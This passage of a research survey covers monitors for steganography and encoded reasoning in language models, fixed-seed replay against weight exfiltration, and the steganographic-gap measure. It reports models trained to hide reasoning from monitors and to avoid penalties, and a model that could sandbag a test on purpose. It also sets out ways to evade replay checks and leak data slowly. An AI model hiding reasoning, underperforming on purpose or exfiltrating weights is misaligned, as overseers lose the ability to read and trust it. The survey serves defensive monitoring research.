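Alignment training makes such differences more likely. Yang and colleagues found that it lowers entropy, so a base model used as the reference will often be uncertain where an aligned model is not. The gap may narrow once the reference model has some of the aligned model's text as context. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but a small aligned model supplied a single word wherever the base model had no strong first choice. A few words of typical assistant style, such as "Sure", made the base model nearly as certain as an aligned one.

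Planning is another innocent explanation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Before the model began the line, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active inside it. The line ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit". A reference model that plans a different rhyme could be uncertain about a word that the writing model chose much earlier.

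Fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities whether or not it teaches a code, so Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, argue that changes in perplexity or KL divergence are weak evidence against a fine-tuned model. They support this with a calculation in which a large payload causes only a small divergence. The calculation assumes that the token the code requires is always almost as likely as the model's first choice, so it probably overstates how much such a model could hide unnoticed. Their experiments support the argument better, because perplexity and divergence stayed within the range they consider normal for heavy fine-tuning in most of the models they trained to leak secrets. Simple probes on the models' activations usually distinguished these models from the originals more clearly, although the most accurate probes required knowledge of the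 code.

A monitor can test whether a word choice is a code or a habit by changing the quantity that the word might encode. If the model switches from "gray" to "overcast" every time the running total changes from even to odd, the word carries information about the total. If the choice were only a habit, the model would keep writing "gray". This test requires guessing which quantity to change, which is easy for a running total but hard for an unknown plan.

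Nobody appears to have tested whether comparing the two entropies can detect encoded reasoning. The nearest support comes from work on subliminal learning, in which Liu and colleagues found the few tokens that carried most of the signal by comparing probabilities, not entropies, under two sets of instructions.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have tested a monitor for encoded reasoning that reads only the uncertain tokens. Research on detecting hidden messages in text has concentrated on older techniques. Yan and colleagues review 60 detection methods but list only five as adaptable to large language models.

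The closest test concerns ordinary reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* kept only some of the sentences in a chain of thought and had the model answer from those. With half or more of the reasoning removed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept 78% to 90% of its original accuracy on AIME 2025 problems when the remaining sentences were chosen at random, 60% to 89% when they were those with the highest average entropy, and 40% to 79% when they were those with the lowest. Across six models, keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than random selection on these problems and no better on a set of logic puzzles.

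These results suggest that a monitor looking only at uncertain tokens could miss much of a model's reasoning, because the relevant content is spread throughout the text. They are weaker evidence about hidden codes, which could still depend on a few uncertain tokens even if the visible argument doesn't.

A direct experiment would need models known to use a code. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes possible subjects, models that learned to encode their reasoning to avoid penalties, and confirms that the encoded tokens helped the models solve the task. Schulz and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the text must appear to reason about a different topic, and say that no earlier work had met it. The experiment should therefore include both obvious substitutions and the best-disguised reasoning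 that researchers can train models to produce.

It could work as follows:

1. Train some models to use a code in synonyms, where a reference model is uncertain, and others to use a code in numbers or formatting, where it is nearly certain. Train control models on similar text without a code.
2. Confirm that each code matters, by checking that the model's accuracy falls when the encoded choices are scrambled but the visible meaning stays the same.
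3. Give the same detailed check to several monitors, each limited to 20% of the tokens. One selects the tokens with the highest reference entropy, one selects at random, one selects the highest surprisal relative to entropy, and one selects the largest differences between the writing model and the reference model. Another monitor checks every token.
4. Set each monitor to flag 1% of the control texts, then compare how many encoded texts it finds. With 1,000 control texts, that allows about ten false alarms.
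5. Replace the tokens that each monitor selected with fresh draws from the reference model, and measure how much of the hidden reasoning survives.
6. Repeat the test with codes that the researchers did not use to develop the monitors, and with models trained to avoid them.

The fifth step shows whether the monitor found the tokens that carry the code or only recognised an unusual style. Researchers could express the result as a steganographic gap, which *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) defines as how much more useful a text is to a reader who can decode it than to an equally able reader who can't. If replacing the tokens the monitor selected closes the gap, its selection included the tokens that carried the code.

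Monitoring only high-entropy tokens would pass the test if it found nearly as many encoded texts as the full check and clearly more than checking randomly chosen tokens, including when the code was in numbers or formatting. If it worked only when the code was in synonym choices, developers could still use it to decide where to run compute-heavy checks, but they would need a separate check for the predictable tokens. If choosing tokens where the models differ worked much better, the monitor should check those tokens, whatever their entropy.

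## Which checks work when token choices look normal?

An intruder who controls the server that runs a language model can hide an encrypted file in the model's output. Whenever the model is equally likely to write "gray" or "overcast", the server writes the word that matches the next bit of the file. Each word still appears as often as it should, so surprisal and perplexity don't reveal the message. But if someone else fixed the sampler's random numbers in advance, a monitor that knows those numbers can work out which word should have appeared and check whether it did.

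This check doesn't help when the model itself has learned a code, because the sampler then works correctly. In that case, a monitor can compare how much the text helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps a reader who doesn't know the code.

### One correct token at each position

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use fixed-seed replay to protect a model's weights, the parameters someone would need to run a copy of it. Data centres that serve models often exchange hundreds of gigabytes with users every day. If an intruder could fill a terabyte of replies a day with weights, an outside accomplice could receive a one-terabyte model in about that time. The provider can't close this route because it has to answer its users.

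Replay works as follows:

1. The provider logs each prompt and response, along with the seed for the sampler's random numbers, which the intruder must not be able to choose.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged responses at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and response in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the sampler should have drawn at each position.
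5. It compares that token with the one the user received.

The trusted server reads the text as the user received it, so one wrong token doesn't disturb the comparison at later positions. Checking short texts this way is roughly three to five times as efficient as generating them. The server can also check a sample instead of every response. If 1% of responses carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

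vLLM, a widely used program for running models, draws tokens with the same calculation as the Gumbel watermark. Written with logarithms, the rule is to pick the candidate with the highest

score(v) = ln p(v) − ln(−ln r(v))

where r(v) is the candidate's random number. For a 50/50 choice between "gray" and "overcast" with r values of 0.6 and 0.9, the scores are −0.02 and 1.56, so "overcast" wins by a margin of 1.58. The model's entropy at this position is still 1 bit, but the seed has already settled the choice. If the server writes "gray" to send a 0, replay reveals a mismatch.

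Replay can be evaded by an intruder who can choose the seeds and hide a message in them, or who can predict which responses the provider will check and hide messages in the others. The logs and the checking server must also be secure. Replay doesn't detect data that leaves by another route, such as the timing of replies. It works on watermarked text, but if the sampler uses a watermark key, the checking server needs that key too.

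### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server normally processes several users' requests in one batch, whose size can change the order of the additions. As Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42*, a provider can prevent this by no longer adjusting batches to demand, but it can then handle far fewer requests. It can also rewrite the low-level code so that batch size doesn't matter, which adds a fixed overhead to every request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, code and batch size are the same, so a checker with complete records could repeat the calculation exactly without either change.

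Without such measures, a model can produce different texts from the same seed. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and found that the responses diverged at about 5% of the positions they recorded. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, the figure was 0.2%.

Rounding can change which token is chosen only if the two leading scores are almost equal after the sampler adds its random numbers. A margin of 1.58 is far too wide for that, even though the model gave both tokens the same probability. A near-tie can also occur when one token has almost all the probability. For example, if "gray" has a probability of 98% and an r of 0.5, and "overcast" has 2% and an r of 0.986, their scores are 0.346 and 0.350.

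For a choice between two tokens at temperature 1, the chance that the scores end up within a small distance d of each other is about

2 × d × p(1 − p)

because the difference between the two random terms follows a logistic distribution. The table uses d = 0.05.

| Probabilities | Entropy in bits | Chance of a near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.47 | 0.9% |
| 98% / 2% | 0.14 | 0.2% |
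| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Near-ties are therefore more common at uncertain tokens, but even a 50/50 choice is a near-tie only 2.5% of the time. An entropy gate would select every 50/50 choice, while replay leaves real doubt only about the near-ties.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how often honest replays disagree. Four models answered 250 prompts from real conversations, using up to 512 tokens per answer.

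| Model | Mismatched tokens | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

The mismatches were concentrated at near-ties. Between 10% and 40% of tokens in the group with the narrowest margins came out differently, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the group with the widest margins. The last two models in the table use only some of their components for each token, and a tiny numerical change might switch which ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the higher mismatch rates, but four models are too few to test it.

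### How much can still leak?

A checker that tolerates honest mismatches also leaves the intruder some room. To limit it, Rinberg and colleagues give each token two scores. The first estimates how likely rounding was to make this token win. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write it as

ln Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

where the gap is the distance between the token's score and the winner's, σ is the assumed size of the numerical noise, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With σ = 0.1, a token 0.1 behind the winner had about a 24% chance of overtaking it. For a token 1.0 behind, the chance was less than one in a trillion.

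The second score is the token's rank in the model's original predictions, before the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues added it because the first score is imperfect. For the largest model they tested, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible first score, but most of the tokens a model writes are among its top 16 predictions. The two scores sort tokens into three classes, shown here with a rank limit of 8:

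| Class | First score | Model's rank | Most a token can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the number of tokens that would pass |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Lower | About 17 bits |

At most positions only one token would pass as safe, and log₂ 1 is zero, so a safe token there can't carry anything.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts with models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, an intruder who avoided dangerous tokens could leak less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so stealing the one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The false positive rate is given as below 0.01 in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in its list of results. A 500-token response would contain about five false flags at the first rate, but only one response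 in 20 would contain any at the second.

The theoretical maximum is about 17 bits per token, the information in a free choice from the whole vocabulary, so 0.5% is about 0.1 bits per token. A server that used all 17 bits would write gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. An intruder who wanted the text to look normal would already be limited to the model's entropy, which Pang and Bai measured at 0.62 to 1.56 bits per token in three other models. Compared with that limit, replay slows the theft by a factor of roughly 6 to 16. The comparison is rough because the models and sampling settings differ, but it suggests that much of the 200-fold slowdown comes from requiring the text to look normal.

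Small secrets remain at risk at 0.1 bits per token, because a 128-bit encryption key fits into about 1,300 tokens. The limit could be lower if the intruder's accomplice doesn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues found more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If those positions never had more than two acceptable tokens, the intruder could leak little more than 0.02 bits per token, provided the system also prevented searches for favourable sequences.

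The limit also depends on the text. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts but smaller ones on very unpredictable text. The paper concludes that the checker's tolerance should vary with local entropy.

### Adding up evidence across responses

Honest responses contain up to five or six mismatches on average, so a single mismatch means little. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore look for a pattern over many responses. Their program checks whether each of seven events occurs in a response. The first is any mismatch, and the other six are a mismatch with a margin above each of six thresholds, from about 0.04 to 2.2. The researchers used 125 honest responses to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate each event's rate in honest responses. To be safe, they used an upper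 limit for that rate, q.

Each event has its own running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After every response, the program multiplies the total by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The program chooses λ from earlier responses only. It sets λ to zero unless the event has been happening more often than q, and never lets it exceed 0.5/q.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is at its maximum of 5. A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one without it halves the evidence. If the event happens honestly 10% of the time, the average factor is

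0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so honest traffic doesn't increase the evidence on average. Five responses in a row with the event would multiply it by about 5,000.

The alarm goes off when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. In the example, five such responses would raise the average to about 720, even if the other six totals stayed at 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in estimating q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. Raising the alarm at the first dangerous token would have no such limit, because even a rare honest error eventually happens.

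Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first tested a simpler attack, in which the intruder can see the model's probabilities but not the sampler's random numbers. This intruder doesn't know which token the sampler should pick, so some of the mismatches have wide margins. They drew 1,000 sequences of 250 responses for each model. The alarm went off in every sequence with the attack and in none without it. The median time to the alarm was 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. At the estimated rates and with responses of typical length, the intruder could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits by the median alarm, enough for a few encryption keys but a negligible part of a model. When the intruder also knew the random numbers, some very slow leaks went undetected.

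They also tested a rule that sorts tokens into the three classes of Rinberg and colleagues and raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule missed the simpler attack every time and raised a false alarm in every honest sequence. It missed the attack because the attack used tokens that the model had ranked highly, which the rule classes as suspicious at worst. False alarms can occur because honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token whose random number was high, and the rule can class that token as dangerous if the replay disagrees. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine token classifications into an alarm, so the result counts against this rule but not against their limit on leakage.

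The 1,000 sequences all came from one pool of 250 responses per model, so they provide little evidence of how much the results would vary with new prompts. The 1% guarantee also depends on the prompts, model and serving system staying the same as during calibration. If users start asking for more unpredictable text, honest mismatches may become more common, and the provider would have to measure them again.

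Grouping tokens by entropy could help with part of this problem. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, their companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, sets a separate alarm threshold for each level of entropy, so that honest tokens have the same false alarm rate at every level. With a single threshold, most false alarms would probably come from uncertain tokens, where near-ties are more common, while the check would be more lenient than necessary at predictable ones. The test covers a fixed number of tokens in one response, so its guarantee doesn't extend to monitoring without an end date.

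### When the model itself writes the code

Replay compares the server's output with what a trusted copy of the same model would have written, so it accepts anything that is normal for that model. If the model has learned to write "gray" whenever a running total is even, the trusted copy has learned it too. The copy assigns the same probabilities and draws the same word, so there is no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no defence if the model's intended behaviour includes revealing its weights.

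Replay can still confirm which model wrote a text. *DiFR* (2025), which introduces the first of the two scores, reports near-perfect detection of a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, from at most 300 tokens of output. Once a monitor has ruled out a tampered server, it can focus on the model.

Other defences cover only part of this problem. Paraphrasing can preserve a code that lies in the meaning of a text, and the training penalty that Liu and colleagues tested against subliminal learning works only for traits the developer has specified. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, uses the "steganographic gap" to compare what two readers can do with a text: a receiver, who may know the code, and a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. For encoded reasoning, the receiver is the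 model that wrote the text, so a monitor can test it directly. When an intruder sends data to an unknown accomplice, the monitor has no receiver to test, so replay is more practical.

### How much does the text help each reader?

The monitor picks a task with known answers and measures each reader's accuracy with and without the text:

benefit = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

steganographic gap = receiver's benefit − sentinel's benefit

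Dividing the gap by the receiver's benefit gives a normalised version:

normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's benefit / receiver's benefit)

It is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

One of the paper's experiments shows how this works. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to accept the application. In the training data, the decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and financial details alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. The summaries never mentioned nationality, but the model learned to use numbered lists for English applicants and dashes for Welsh ones. From these summaries, it got 100% of the decisions right, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries got 66%. If both would score 50% by guessing without a summary, the results are:

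receiver's benefit = 100 − 50 = 50 points

sentinel's benefit = 66 − 50 = 16 points

steganographic gap = 50 − 16 = 34 points

normalised gap = 1 − 16/50 = 0.68

Anwar and colleagues ran the same test on five other codes, such as choosing between "employment" and "job" or describing the same facts favourably or unfavourably. The gap was between 27 and 52 points for all six codes, including two that relied on the text's meaning and had survived paraphrasing almost intact.

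In another experiment, models had to track whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another learned those codewords plus "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the four-codeword model was the receiver and a model without codewords was the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. The reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the sentinel's by about 4. With the two-codeword model as receiver, the gap was 0.70. The gap was 0.29 when the two-codeword model was the sentinel for the four-codeword model, and about zero when the same model played both roles.

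In the third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a proper cipher while it put a backdoor into a program. They then measured how well different models could find the secret input that activated the backdoor. The gap between the models grew as the researchers increased the number of training examples from 2,000 to 6,000.

All of these codes were planted, and a reader would notice some of them immediately. The experiments show that the gap responds to known codes as it should, but not how well it would reveal a subtle code that a model had developed during ordinary training.

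### The choice of sentinel and task

A sentinel can score badly for reasons unrelated to a code. In one version of the loan experiment, the model wrote headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. The sentinel scored 48%, which gave a gap of 52 points. Much of that gap came from the unfamiliar style of the summaries. When the sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, it scored 65%, and the gap shrank to 35 points.

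A weaker sentinel can also make the gap too small. When a model with 3 billion parameters read the unencoded reasoning of one with 14 billion, the gap was negative because the smaller model had done worse without help and had more to gain. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists with very capable ones, a code is a more likely explanation than a difference in skill. In the coin task, sentinels that reasoned for longer worked out the codewords more often, which reduced the gap.

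Text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In a separate loan experiment, a model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively without naming their nationality. Both the trained model and an untrained sentinel predicted the biased decisions with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so this wasn't steganography by this definition, but the tone still carried the bias into the decision.

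The result also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues used a simple letter cipher to encode the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were enough. When the task was to recognise whether the model had written that it was being evaluated, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more of the words, which a monitor that tested only the mathematics would have missed.

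Using more tasks helps, but the paper proves that for any finite set of tasks, someone could construct a hidden message that is useless for all of them but useful for another. A message may also be useful only when combined with a fact that the test leaves out, such as something an AI agent will find on the web after its release. A model that recognises the test could also deliberately do badly as the receiver, which would shrink the gap. To do this without being detected, it would have to match the sentinel's accuracy, so Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once.
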